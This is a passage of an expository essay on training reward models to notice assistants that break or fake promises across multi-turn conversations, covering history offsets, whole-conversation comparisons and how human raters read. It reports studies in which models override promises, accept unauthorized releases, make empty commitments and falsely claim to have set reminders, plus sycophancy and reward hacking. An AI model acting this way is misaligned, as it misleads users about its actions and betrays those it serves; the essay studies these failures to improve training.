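The last experiment replaced the supplied record with a ledger that the model maintained. Two tools let it record a promise and update its status, and it received the ledger after every message. Override almost disappeared in four of the five models, falling from 67% to 6% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 4% in Gemma. But without the policy, the models recorded cancellations from people without standing as releases in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on those entries. Adding the ledger to the policy raised gpt-6-luna's strict accuracy from 49% to 83%. The other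 four models improved by 4 to 10 points, within the margin of error.

The episodes are scripted and in English, only the creditor ever answers a question, and most results rest on one run per episode. They also test how models act, while a reward model has to judge actions. They are still relevant to the defender's argument, because the smaller models booked the room even though the creditor's cancellation and the model's own acknowledgement of it appeared earlier in the same conversation. A reward model built from a similar language model could fail in the same way when deciding whether a booking was a breach. The study's scoring avoided this problem because the script determined who had standing and whether the promise still held, and a program checked what the model did. A language model judged only whether messages to the creditor asked for confirmation or reported a dropped promise.

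For an override, the scorer penalizes the reply that books the room. An unauthorized release has two candidate turns. The assistant first errs when it accepts a colleague's cancellation without asking Alice, but it breaks the promise only when the agenda becomes final and it books nothing. Between those turns, it could still ask her and correct the mistake. The difference formula allows a partial penalty at the first turn, which would be canceled if the assistant later asked Alice, and the rest at the second.

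It is unclear whether the person who receives a promise can always cancel it. The philosopher Pruss (2015) imagines a manager who promises to fire an employee if he is inexcusably late again. The promise would be pointless if the employee could release the manager from it after arriving late, so Pruss considers the possibility that some promises don't allow release by the person who receives them. Similarly, a tenant might ask her assistant not to help her write to her landlord tonight, however much she insists, because she is angry. If the assistant agrees and she insists at midnight, she is trying to cancel a promise made for exactly that situation. A scorer that let users cancel every promise would penalize the assistant for keeping this one.

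### Promises that were empty when made

Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that it will write to her on Friday if her landlord still hasn't answered. If the assistant runs only when she sends a message, it can't keep that promise. On Friday there will be no reply to penalize, so the fault lies in the reply that made the promise.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often this happens. They wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay rent tomorrow morning, and gave them to models in five set-ups. One had no tools, another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory across conversations, or passing a task to human staff.

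With no tools and no description of what the assistant could do, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they promised something impossible, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, had a lower failure rate of 4.4%, mostly because it said plainly when it couldn't do what the user wanted. The comparison is loose because GPT-6.1 Sol ran separately with different sampling settings and, as the judge, graded its own replies.

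The same words can be a sound promise or an empty one, depending on what the assistant can do and what it does. "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" is empty from an assistant without a scheduler and sound from one that sets the reminder in the same turn. If the assistant has a scheduler but doesn't use it, the promise could be kept, but nothing ensures that it will be. Tang and colleagues therefore had a language model pick out the promises without information about the assistant's set-up, then used fixed rules to compare each promise with the assistant's tools and with whether the assistant would run again.

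A reward model also needs those facts, which the dialogue may not contain. Developers often list an assistant's tools in its prompt, but according to Tang and colleagues they "almost never say whether the agent will run again". Without those facts, the reward model could penalize good replies from an assistant that can set reminders.

A checker that is given the facts can detect empty promises fairly well at the turn they are made. Compared with human labels, it caught 92% of the failures, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were real failures. It often mistook an honest refusal or a clarifying question for an empty promise. Even if all such disputed cases are counted in the models' favour, the failure rate is at least 31.5%. When Tang and colleagues ran the checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite the flagged ones, the failure rate without tools fell by 42.5 points. Telling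 the models what they could and couldn't do lowered that rate to 25.0%, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.

Training data may offer reward models few chances to learn to penalize empty promises. Tang and colleagues searched two large public logs of chatbot conversations for suitable requests, and none passed their review. In logs from 2023 and 2024, they estimate about 0.39 empty promises per 1,000 assistant replies, because users seldom asked for anything to happen later. A reward model trained on similar conversations would see very few examples, even if it were given the list of tools.

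### Disloyalty spread over many turns

Except for the promise with no deadline, each case so far has a turn that a well-informed scorer could mark down. Disloyalty can also build up over several replies that are each acceptable on their own. Suppose that over a week the assistant tells the landlord in one message that the tenant would hate to move, in another that she needs an answer soon, and in a third that similar flats nearby cost more. None of the messages mentions her limit, and each is a normal thing to say. From all three, the landlord can infer that he can raise the rent.

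How often this matters is unclear, and two studies suggest different answers. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) had a language model rate each reply in mental health conversations, showing it only the reply and the user message just before it. The average of these ratings closely tracked ratings of the full conversations, so most of the risk the model found was visible in single exchanges. The paper acknowledges that such ratings can't estimate how earlier context changes the meaning of an exchange, which is what matters for promises.

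*FIGS* (2026) rated whole conversations of five replies for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and had the judge quote the sentence that showed the failure most clearly. Only 6% of those sentences came from the first reply, and 57% to 63% came from the last two. The failures grew as pressure, flattery and personal disclosures accumulated. The judge could quote a sentence from each failing conversation, but the failure may have begun before that sentence.

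The difference formula always assigns the penalty to some message. Suppose a careful judge would deduct nothing after the first or second hint to the landlord, but three points once the assistant has given all three. The three messages then score 0, 0 and −3 for their hints. If the order were different, a different hint would take the whole penalty. Deducting one point per hint instead would penalize an assistant that gave only one hint and did no harm. The first method gets the total right, and penalizing the last message makes some sense because the assistant could have stopped before sending it. But the scorer has to read the first two messages to know that the third deserves the penalty.

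## What comparing two replies to the same history can and cannot teach

So far, a careful judge has supplied the right scores. A reward model has to infer them from raters' choices, and in the standard data each choice is between two replies to the same history. Even if every rater reads the whole conversation and chooses well, their choices show only how much better one reply is than another after a given history, not whether it was good that the conversation reached that history.

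### The gap and the offset

As Lambert notes, adding one constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged. Because raters compare replies only within a history, the constant can also differ from one history to the next. Call it the history offset, b(h), a number that depends only on the history and is added to the score of every reply to it. Then

[ r(h, B) + b(h) ] − [ r(h, A) + b(h) ] = r(h, B) − r(h, A)

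The offset b changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss that the reward model minimises. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove this for pairs and longer rankings of replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, includes the same result. Wu and colleagues conclude that the scores of replies to different prompts should not be compared directly, since a suitable offset can reverse any such comparison.

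In the tenant's case, after the assistant has promised secrecy, 92% of raters choose the discreet reply B over reply A, which gives away her limit. That puts B's score 2.4 points above A's. The scores in the earlier table were −1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, but 9.0 and 11.4 fit the raters' choices equally well. Collecting more choices between A and B would measure the gap more precisely without favouring either pair of scores.

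Enough comparisons between replies to the same history determine the replies' scores except for an offset, a single amount added to all of them. If two reward models agree on the gap between every pair of replies, their scores can differ only by such an offset. However, *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning from how strongly people prefer one reply over another, points out that comparisons can relate only items that are linked by similar comparisons. Standard data often has just two replies per history, so most of the links have to come from the reward model treating similar conversations alike.

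### What the gap can teach about a promise

The fixed gaps are enough to support much of the defender's case. In the earlier table, B led A by 2.4 points when the assistant had promised secrecy, and by 0.9 when the tenant had shared her limit in confidence but received no promise. After she released the assistant from its promise, B trailed by 0.6. No offset can change these gaps. A reward model can therefore learn from raters' choices that the promise added 1.5 points to B's lead and that the release reversed the order. So it can learn from pairs of single replies to penalize breaking a promise relative to keeping it.

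The choices don't show which of the two scores changed with the history. In the table, B stays at 1.4 and A falls when there is a promise to break. Holding A at zero and giving B scores of 2.4, 0.9 and −0.6 would fit the choices just as well. Under those scores, a leak is not penalized, and discretion gets a bonus that depends on the history.

The same ambiguity complicates tests of trained reward models, because an identical reply can score differently after two histories for reasons unrelated to the reply. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which the reply stayed fixed and only a demographic attribute in the prompt changed. Replies that a model had written for the version with a white person scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the version with a black person. Replies written for the black person's version also scored higher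 under the white person's version, by 0.153. An offset could explain a rise common to all replies, but not the remaining 0.178, which is a change in the gap between the two groups of replies. The paper takes this change as a sign that the reward model gives higher scores to content tailored to the prompt. To find out whether a reward model uses a promise, a tester should likewise check whether the gap between two replies changes, as the history edit test does, because an offset alone could change one reply's score.

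### What the choices leave out

Sometimes both replies break the promise. Suppose reply C tells the landlord that the tenant can't go above 1,500 and would hate to move. A rater shown A and C will pick A, which gives away less. The reward model learns that A is better than C, and the loss is the same whether A and C score −4 and −5 or 5 and 4. The choice doesn't show that both are bad or how far either falls short of the discreet reply B.

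The more often a model leaks, the more often both replies in a pair leak. If each reply independently has a 90% chance of leaking, both leak in 81% of pairs, and exactly one leaks in only 18%. At a 50% chance, exactly one leaks in half of all pairs. Bad habits that a model shows almost every time are therefore the hardest to correct by comparing its own replies. Adding a reply from another model or a person would solve this particular problem.

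Ratings of single replies on a fixed scale would also show that both are poor. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports that in the validation part of HelpSteer, a public dataset with such ratings, 57 of the 378 prompts with four rated replies had the same helpfulness rating for all four. Choices between those replies could reveal little about helpfulness, while the ratings show whether all four were good or all were bad.

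Raters who choose between two messages to the landlord also can't use that choice to show whether the assistant should have promised secrecy. Both messages follow the same history, including the promise, so a rater who thinks the promise was rash can only choose the better continuation. Another rater may have compared the promise with a reply that promised nothing, but that earlier choice came before anyone knew whether the assistant would keep the promise or whether the promise would hurt the tenant.

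More generally, these comparisons don't show how good it is to have reached a given history. The same limit appears in robotics. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) derives scores for a robot's actions from expert demonstrations, and finds that the demonstrations show which actions the expert prefers in a given state but not how good it is to be in that state. These scores contain an unknown offset for each state, just as a reward model's scores do for each history.

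### Why the offset drops out of single-turn training

The offset does no harm in the most common form of preference training. In single-turn training, the policy tries to earn a high average score while paying a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model π₀. For each history, the best policy under this objective is

π(a | h) = π₀(a | h) × exp( r(h, a) / β ) / Z(h)

where Z(h) is the sum of π₀(a′ | h) × exp( r(h, a′) / β ) over all possible replies a′, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding b(h) to every score multiplies the top of the fraction by exp(b(h)/β). It multiplies every term in Z(h) by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

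Suppose the starting model writes reply A 70% of the time and reply B 30% of the time, and β is 1. The trained policy writes B about 83% of the time whether the scores for A and B are −1.0 and 1.4 or 9.0 and 11.4. The policy also cannot move towards histories with a high offset, because the dataset supplies the histories and each conversation ends after one reply.

The cancellation is exact for the ideal policy, but not for every practical algorithm. GRPO, a popular algorithm, has the policy write a group of replies to each history and trains on the difference between each reply's score and the group's average. An offset shifts the score and the average equally, so it cancels at every step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older standard algorithm, trains a second model to predict the average score. Wu and colleagues prove that two reward models with identical preference information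 can produce different PPO updates, because the second model has to learn the offset before it can be subtracted. They propose training on score differences between pairs of replies. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the resulting model's replies to those of a PPO-trained model 57.0% of the time, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

Cancelling the offset doesn't help when every reply that raters compared breaks the promise. The trained policy depends on the reward gap between a leak and a discreet reply. If no rater compared the two after that history or a similar one, the reward model's estimate of that gap is a guess.

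### How offsets enter multi-turn training

In multi-turn training, the policy writes several replies in one conversation, so its earlier replies help to determine the later histories. The total for a conversation of T replies is

[ r(h₁, a₁) + … + r(h_T, a_T) ] + [ b(h₁) + … + b(h_T) ]

The first offset, b(h₁), still drops out because it is the same for every conversation with the same opening. The later offsets remain because different early replies lead to different histories.

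*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* starts each rollout, or practice conversation, from a real counselling conversation. The policy writes up to four replies, with a language model playing the patient in between. Training compares the mean score of these replies with the means of other rollouts in the same group and applies the result to the policy's replies as a whole. This comparison removes the effect of the rollouts' shared starting point, but each rollout then has its own history.

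A short version of the tenant's conversation shows what can go wrong. She tells the assistant her limit and asks it to keep the limit secret. The assistant either promises to do so or moves on without promising. Raters prefer the promise 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.0, so let the promise score 1.0 and the other reply 0. The assistant then writes to the landlord, either leaving out the limit or including it, and the scores for these messages come from the earlier table. The three columns below differ only in the offset added to these scores when the history contains the promise.

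| What the assistant does | No offset | Offset of −3 after the promise | Offset of +3 after the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises, then is discreet | 2.4 | −0.6 | 5.4 |
| Promises, then leaks the limit | 0.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| Doesn't promise, then is discreet | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Doesn't promise, then leaks the limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three columns predict the same rater choices at both turns, so response-level data cannot distinguish them, however much is collected. With no offset, the best course is to promise and keep the promise. With an offset of −3, the best course is to avoid promising, even though raters preferred the promise. With an offset of +3, promising and then leaking scores higher than staying discreet without a promise. In every column, a reward model that passes the history edit test still scores the leak below the discreet message at the turn of the breach.

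Some changes to the scores are harmless in multi-turn training because they never change which policies are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) discusses a well-known kind called potential shaping, in which whatever is subtracted after reaching a state is added to the step that leads there. In the tenant's conversation, the offset of −3 would be harmless if the promise itself scored 3 points more. But the promise would then lead the other first reply by 4.0 points, and the reward model would predict that 98% of raters prefer it, when only 73% do. The raters' choices at the first turn therefore rule out the 3 extra points for the promise, but not the offset.

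We also can't tell from raters' choices whether a reward model's output measures the change that the last reply made or the value of the whole conversation so far. In the example from the proof that turn scores can add up to any verdict on a conversation, the transcript was worth 2.0 after the leak and 4.4 after the discreet message, and the right turn scores were the changes that these replies made, −1.0 and 1.4. Both pairs of numbers differ by 2.4, so raters' choices fit either one. If the output measures the value so far, adding up the scores wrongly counts a good early turn again at each later one.

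The robotics paper shows that raw scores can fail in practice. In two simulated robot-arm tasks, agents trained on them stopped improving early, which the paper attributes to agents staying in common states instead of making progress. Subtracting an estimate of the average score of 16 random actions in the same state let agents do almost as well as ones trained on a detailed reward for the true task. Training robots on demonstrations differs greatly from training chatbots on preferences, but the unknown offset is of the same mathematical kind.

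Subtracting an average assumes that all histories are equally good on average, so it doesn't recover the unknown offset for each history. If we average over replies A and B, the discreet message scores 1.2 after the promise but 0.45 without one. The same message scores higher because there was a promise to break, so the policy gains by making unnecessary promises.

### What trained reward models do with the offset

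A defender can reply that the offsets in the table are arbitrary, while those of a real reward model are not. Nothing in the loss would lead a real model to subtract exactly 3 points whenever an assistant makes a promise. One network scores every history, and it tends to give similar texts similar scores. If raters mark down leaks in thousands of conversations, the network will probably give leaks low scores in general, including after a history where both replies in the training pair leaked.

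*Poolwise* supports this answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well reward models choose good replies from a pool that spans many prompts, where offsets between prompts matter. The pool held 1,512 replies to the 378 HelpSteer prompts, and people had rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models each selected the top 30%. The selected replies averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

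They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other replies to the same prompt, written by two small language models. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected replies for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The per-prompt offsets that the subtraction removed had therefore carried information about which prompts had good replies. The three models trained on pairwise choices lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as the three trained on ratings. Pairwise choices do not determine the offset, so any information it carried in those models must have come from generalization.

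Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that the offsets can differ greatly from human judgement. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, 34% to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores lay between prompts, while the human ratings hardly varied from prompt to prompt. More troublingly, in the demographic test, a reward model scored the same reply higher when the prompt mentioned a white person. The offset that generalization produces may reflect superficial features of the history.

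All this evidence concerns how helpful replies are, mostly to single requests. It doesn't show that the offset tracks whether the assistant was right to make a promise six turns earlier. A reward model that gives low scores to replies in tense conversations might make the policy avoid such conversations, including ones the user needs to have.

Developers can set the offsets deliberately by collecting ratings. If a reward model gives reply i a score rᵢ and people rate it hᵢ, and the error eᵢ is rᵢ − hᵢ, then the average squared error over n replies to one prompt splits into two parts:

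(1/n) Σ eᵢ² = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

where a bar means the average over the n replies. Differences between replies determine the first part. The second part penalizes a wrong average, which is what the Bradley–Terry loss cannot do.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without the second part. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with it selected replies rated 0.118 points higher but ranked replies within a prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). Shuffling the average ratings among prompts removed the benefit. But a preliminary test of fine-tuning a language model on the selected replies showed no difference, so better selection may not lead to better training.

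Ratings also don't cover everything in a conversation. A rater might give the discreet message a 4 whether or not there was a promise. The offset would then correctly measure the message's quality, but the rater still wouldn't have judged whether the promise was a good idea.

Raters could also compare replies to different histories directly. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) discusses this option and its assumption that people judge all pairs of prompt and reply on one common scale. The paper suggests that small changes of wording probably don't affect which replies are helpful, but warns that the true reward might change sharply between prompts. Promises are a clear example of sharp change, since one added sentence, in which the tenant says the landlord may know her limit, reverses the ranking of A and B.

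### Comparing whole conversations

The direct way to find the missing offset is to ask people which of two whole conversations they prefer. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) extends the Bradley–Terry rule to this case. For two conversations X and Y that start from the same point,

P(X preferred to Y) = σ( total score of X − total score of Y )

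Suppose raters compare the conversation in which the assistant promises and is discreet with the one in which it is discreet without promising. With no offset, the totals differ by 1.0, so 73% of raters should choose the conversation with the promise. That share should be 12% with an offset of −3 and 98% with an offset of +3. The raters' choices would distinguish the three columns of the table, which response-level data could not do.

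Skalse and colleagues show that ideal data comparing whole courses of action from the start determine the reward, up to potential shaping, in the situations that can actually occur. Potential shaping doesn't affect which policy is best. Their proof assumes unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues at Google, 2024) describes training models on comparisons between finished conversations. Its preference model gives the probability P(x ≻ x′ | c) that conversation x is preferred to conversation x′ when both start from the same context c. Feedback comes only at the end, so individual replies don't need labels. The preference model doesn't have to give each conversation a score, so it can represent circular preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. Training aims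 for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy.

Their main reason is that a reply's quality can depend on what happens afterwards. If a user's question is vague, a direct answer usually looks better than a request for more details. The request may lead to a much better answer two turns later, but a rater who compares only the two replies can't see that. They also mention a seller whose opening price seems too high on its own but makes sense as part of a strategy. Similarly, most of a promise's value to the tenant depends on whether the assistant keeps it.

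Lang and colleagues also describe the problem of the missing offset, in different words, when they say that single-turn preferences compare "local" decisions along one conversational path and don't show how those decisions compare with other paths.

They tested an intermediate option in which the judge compares two replies only after a simulation has continued the conversation from each one. The label then reflects the simulated consequences of each reply, though both replies still start from the same history. In the tenant's case, the judge could compare the promise with the other first reply after seeing how the assistant's message to the landlord turned out. However, the continuations come from the policy as it was when the label was made. A promise looks bad if the simulated assistant usually breaks it, and the label becomes out of date once training has taught the assistant to keep its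 promises.

Policies trained on whole-conversation feedback outperformed those trained on single-turn feedback in simulated teacher-student lessons. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preference labels for the main experiment, so the results are weak evidence about whether people can compare long conversations reliably.

### Synthetic conversations in MUSIC

The labels are expensive, and most developers have none. *MUSIC* (December 2025), from researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind, calls it "prohibitively expensive" to have people compare long conversations. Since the two conversations in each pair in standard datasets differ only in the last turn, the paper proposes generating pairs that differ at many turns.

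The procedure begins with a conversation from an existing dataset, cut off after a randomly chosen turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro then continues two copies of this opening separately for up to five more turns, playing both the user and the assistant. In the better conversation, the simulated assistant answers the user. In the worse one, a hidden instruction at each turn tells it to invent a request that resembles the user's but differs in meaning, and to write a good answer to that instead. The invented request doesn't stay in the transcript, so the assistant appears to repeatedly misunderstand the user. No person labels the conversations, because the procedure determines which one is worse.

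The researchers combined about 31,000 of these pairs with about 73,000 from the Skywork preference dataset and used them to train a reward model from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. They used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with one score for each whole conversation. They also trained a baseline model on the Skywork pairs alone.

In the main test, each reward model chose a chatbot's replies over three turns of conversation. At every turn the chatbot wrote 2, 4 or 8 candidates, and the conversation continued from the one the reward model scored highest. The 1,000 opening prompts came from two public datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged which finished conversation was better, seeing each pair twice in opposite orders. Conversations guided by the reward model with the extra data won more often on both sets of prompts, and their lead generally grew with the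 number of candidates.

The extra data also did no harm on RewardBench, a standard test in which reward models choose between replies to the same prompt.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Skywork pairs only | With synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| Chat | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| Harder chat | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| Safety | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Reasoning | 78.6 | 82.5 |

*MUSIC* acknowledges that a Gemini model both generated the data and judged the result. The same model also played the user during the test. The reward model may partly have learned to favor conversations that Gemini rates highly, which would raise its scores from the Gemini judge. The improvement on RewardBench is better evidence here because that benchmark has its own labels, but it mostly covers single turns.

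When a reward model picks among eight candidates, all eight follow the same history, as do both replies in each RewardBench pair. Any offset for that history therefore cancels, and neither test measures what whole-conversation comparisons add in theory. The results suggest that the extra data improved the ranking of replies within a history, but leave open whether it gave the reward model better offsets. Multi-turn training with the two reward models would have tested that.

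The generated pairs also don't teach much about promises. The worse assistant fails by answering a slightly different question each time, which a reader can usually notice from one exchange. An assistant that makes a promise at the second turn and breaks it at the seventh would need a different hidden instruction, telling it to behave well until the promise comes due. *MUSIC* could be adapted for this, but with at most five simulated turns and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the promise and the breach would have to be close together.

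### What whole-conversation labels cost

A choice between two conversations constrains only the difference between their total scores. Suppose raters prefer a conversation in which the assistant keeps a secret without promising to over one in which it promises and then leaks the secret. The mistake might have been the promise, the leak, or both, and a reward model could fit these choices by marking down the promise and ignoring the leak. If two conversations differ at six turns, there is only one label for all six score differences. This credit-assignment problem resembles the combination lock of Kausik and colleagues, where feedback only at the end made learning exponentially harder.

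In a response-level comparison, both replies follow the same history, so the label applies to one known turn. In the two-turn example, these comparisons determine how much higher the discreet message scores than the alternative, both with and without the earlier promise. They leave open only how the conversations with the promise compare with those without it, which can be learned from whole-conversation comparisons that differ in whether the assistant made the promise. A developer could therefore use many comparisons of single replies to find where an assistant went wrong, and add a smaller number of these whole-conversation comparisons.

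In *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for both single turns and whole conversations that mix text and images. Their 30 full-time annotators rated individual turns first and then the entire conversation, on nine qualities such as coherence and awareness of context, and produced 32,459 sets of preference annotations. Judge models learned more from the turn-level preferences, and training directly on whole-conversation preferences often failed to capture the finer distinctions. Still, a model trained on either kind of label could partly predict the other, and predicting turn-level preferences from whole-conversation labels was easier than the reverse.

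Replacing human annotators with language models didn't solve the problem in this study. AI annotators agreed with human ones about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations. In a separate test, five advanced models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, picked the better of two candidates with an average accuracy of 50% to 55%, close to guessing, on both single turns and whole conversations. Newer models may do better. The conversations also contained about five images each, which adds difficulties that a text-only chat wouldn't have.

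Comparing whole conversations takes human raters more work, partly because they have to read two conversations instead of one history and two short replies. Promises add to the work because the label is informative only if the conversation continues until the assistant has kept or broken its word. To learn whether the assistant should have promised secrecy at the second turn, a developer has to obtain every turn up to the message to the landlord, in both versions.

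## What human raters read before they choose

The earlier sections mostly assumed that raters notice a broken promise and judge the reply worse for it. But a rater who has forgotten the promise sees two complete messages to the landlord and has no reason to suspect that the choice between them depends on anything else.

### How missed promises shrink the penalty

In the tenant's case, 92% of raters who have the promise in mind choose the discreet reply B. Raters who missed the promise judge the two messages as if she had released the assistant from it. They choose B only 35% of the time, because reply A is clearer. If q is the share of raters who notice the promise, the share who choose B is

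P(B) = 0.92 × q + 0.35 × (1 − q)

The reward model has no information about which raters noticed. It fits one gap between the two scores to all the raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that gap is log( P(B) / (1 − P(B)) ).

| Raters who notice the promise | Raters who choose B | Learned lead of B over A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 2.40 |
| 90% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 75% | 78% | 1.24 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.56 |
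| 25% | 49% | −0.02 |
| 0% | 35% | −0.60 |

A gap of 2.4 requires near unanimity among raters, so it shrinks by about a quarter if one rater in ten misses the promise, and falls to 0.56 if half miss it. B wins a majority only if more than about 26% of raters notice the promise. Below that share, the reward model learns to score the leak higher, even though the promise is in its input.

The smaller gap also shifts the policy less. In the earlier single-turn example, the starting model wrote the discreet reply 30% of the time. Training on the full gap raised this to 83%, but training on a gap of 0.56 would raise it only to 43%.

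Raters can also remember the promise but miss the release. Suppose half of them miss the promise in the original conversation, and half miss the release in the version where the tenant later says the landlord may know. B then wins 64% of the time in both conversations, so the reward model learns no difference between them, and no one could tell from the labels that it should have.

Hiring more raters gives a more precise estimate of the 64% but doesn't change it. Taking the majority verdict of three raters strengthens whichever preference is already more common. B's share rises from 64% to 70% if half the raters notice the promise, but falls from 41% to 37% if only one in ten does.

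The calculation assumes that raters have the same chance of noticing a promise in every conversation. In practice, they may notice promises in short conversations and miss them in long ones. The reward model could then learn to penalize a leak two turns after the promise but not one twelve turns after it.

### Where raters look

How raters read has received little study. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured it unusually directly. The study blurred all the text on the screen, so that raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them, and recorded where the mouse went. Three hundred native English speakers each judged ten of 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data (described earlier), which gave three raters per comparison. The study uses "prompt" to mean the whole dialogue before the two replies, which corresponds to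 the history.

Raters went back to the history in 26.1% of cases, to the reply they ended up choosing in 38.4%, and to the rejected reply in 25.4%. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% finished on the reply they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a last check before submitting. A rater has to compare the reply with the history to catch a broken promise, and in about three out of four cases raters had only one reading of the history to rely on.

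One reading may be enough for histories this short, which averaged 84 words and had at most 231. Raters read a slightly larger share of the history than of the replies, covering 59% of the words compared with 55%. A word counted as covered if the mouse rested on it for at least 0.16 seconds. Coverage well below 100% is normal because readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the".

Other details are less reassuring about whether raters notice broken promises. Raters skipped more words towards the end of a reply, especially in the one they rejected. If the message to the landlord mentions the 1,500 limit in its last line, some raters may never read that line. In one item that the paper reproduces, a rater spent more time on the user's questions about egg yolks than on the assistant's long-winded answer to them. This is one rater and one item, but a rater who spends less time on the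 assistant's turns could miss a promise made there.

The three raters agreed weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two options to choose from, this means that two raters agreed on roughly 62% of pairs of replies. If raters had split in the same proportion on every pair, that split would be 75 to 25. The 92% assumed in the tenant's case is therefore a much stronger consensus than raters reach on ordinary requests. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while going back and forth between the two replies was associated with disagreement.

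The study leaves the main question open because De Langis and colleagues removed the longest tenth of the items to spare their raters, and a promise is easiest to lose track of in those items. They also did not select pairs in which an earlier turn decides which reply is better. A rater choosing between two answers about how to flavour beef patties has little need for the earlier conversation and may be right not to go back to it.

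### Judging a reply without its history

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had raters judge the same film recommendations after seeing none, part or all of the earlier dialogue. The recommendations came from 40 conversations, each ten or eleven short messages long, in which one person suggests films to another. One group of raters decided whether a recommendation was relevant to the request, and another rated its usefulness on a three-point scale. Each cell below gives Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance.

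| Earlier dialogue shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Raters who did not see the earlier dialogue judged more replies relevant and more useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that raters who lack evidence against a reply give it the benefit of the doubt. In the tenant's case, a rater who had not seen the promise would also be too generous, with no reason to mark down a warm, specific message to the landlord.

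Raters agreed steadily more on relevance as they saw more of the conversation history. On usefulness, they agreed most when they saw part of the dialogue and least when they saw all of it. The usefulness raters also saw the user's next message, which sometimes conflicted with the earlier conversation. For example, the system might suggest a film that had already come up, and the user might then say they planned to watch it. Raters with the full dialogue had to decide whether the earlier conversation or the user's next message counted.

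The extra history also changed raters' judgments. Labels made without any history matched those made with the full history in 61% of cases for relevance and only 15% for usefulness. High agreement among raters is therefore poor evidence that they have judged the reply correctly. If every rater misses the tenant's promise, they may still agree that A is the better message.

These were ratings of single replies on a narrow subject, and there were only 40 of them. Siro and colleagues also had no ratings from the people in the conversations, so they could not say which amount of history led to the right ratings. The study does show that seeing the history can change raters' judgements.

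### How often raters catch a contradiction

There seems to be no published measurement of how often raters notice that a reply breaks an earlier promise. It would be fairly easy to measure this by running the history edit test with three groups of raters. One group would compare A and B after the original conversation, and another after the version in which the tenant doesn't mind the landlord knowing. A third would see the original conversation with the promise highlighted. If the three groups chose B 64%, 35% and 92% of the time, the share of raters who noticed the broken promise without highlighting would be (64 − 35) / (92 − 35), or about half.

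The closest existing evidence concerns chatbots that contradict themselves. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging 30 messages each. Paid raters marked each chatbot message for, among other things, whether it contradicted something the chatbot had said earlier or misremembered something the user had said. Each rater first practised on three prepared conversations with feedback, and had to make fewer than three mistakes on the last to continue.

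Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, compared two sets of labels from different raters for 108 of these conversations, which contained 1,634 chatbot replies. The F1 between the two sets was 44.3 out of 100 for self-contradiction and 48.8 for contradicting the user. The published figures imply that each set marked about 101 replies as self-contradictory and that only about 45 replies were marked in both.

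If every mark were correct and the raters worked independently, each would have caught a little under half of the real self-contradictions. A noticing rate of 44% in the tenant's case would give a learned gap of about 0.42 instead of 2.4. These raters were also told exactly what to look for, unlike raters who compare two replies for general helpfulness.

Some of the disagreement comes from unclear cases, though, and the two kinds of error are hard to separate. The dataset paper *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) collected contradictions that people were asked to write, and it concludes that humans identify such contradictions swiftly. At least three annotators verified every example in its test sets, so unclear cases were unlikely to be included.

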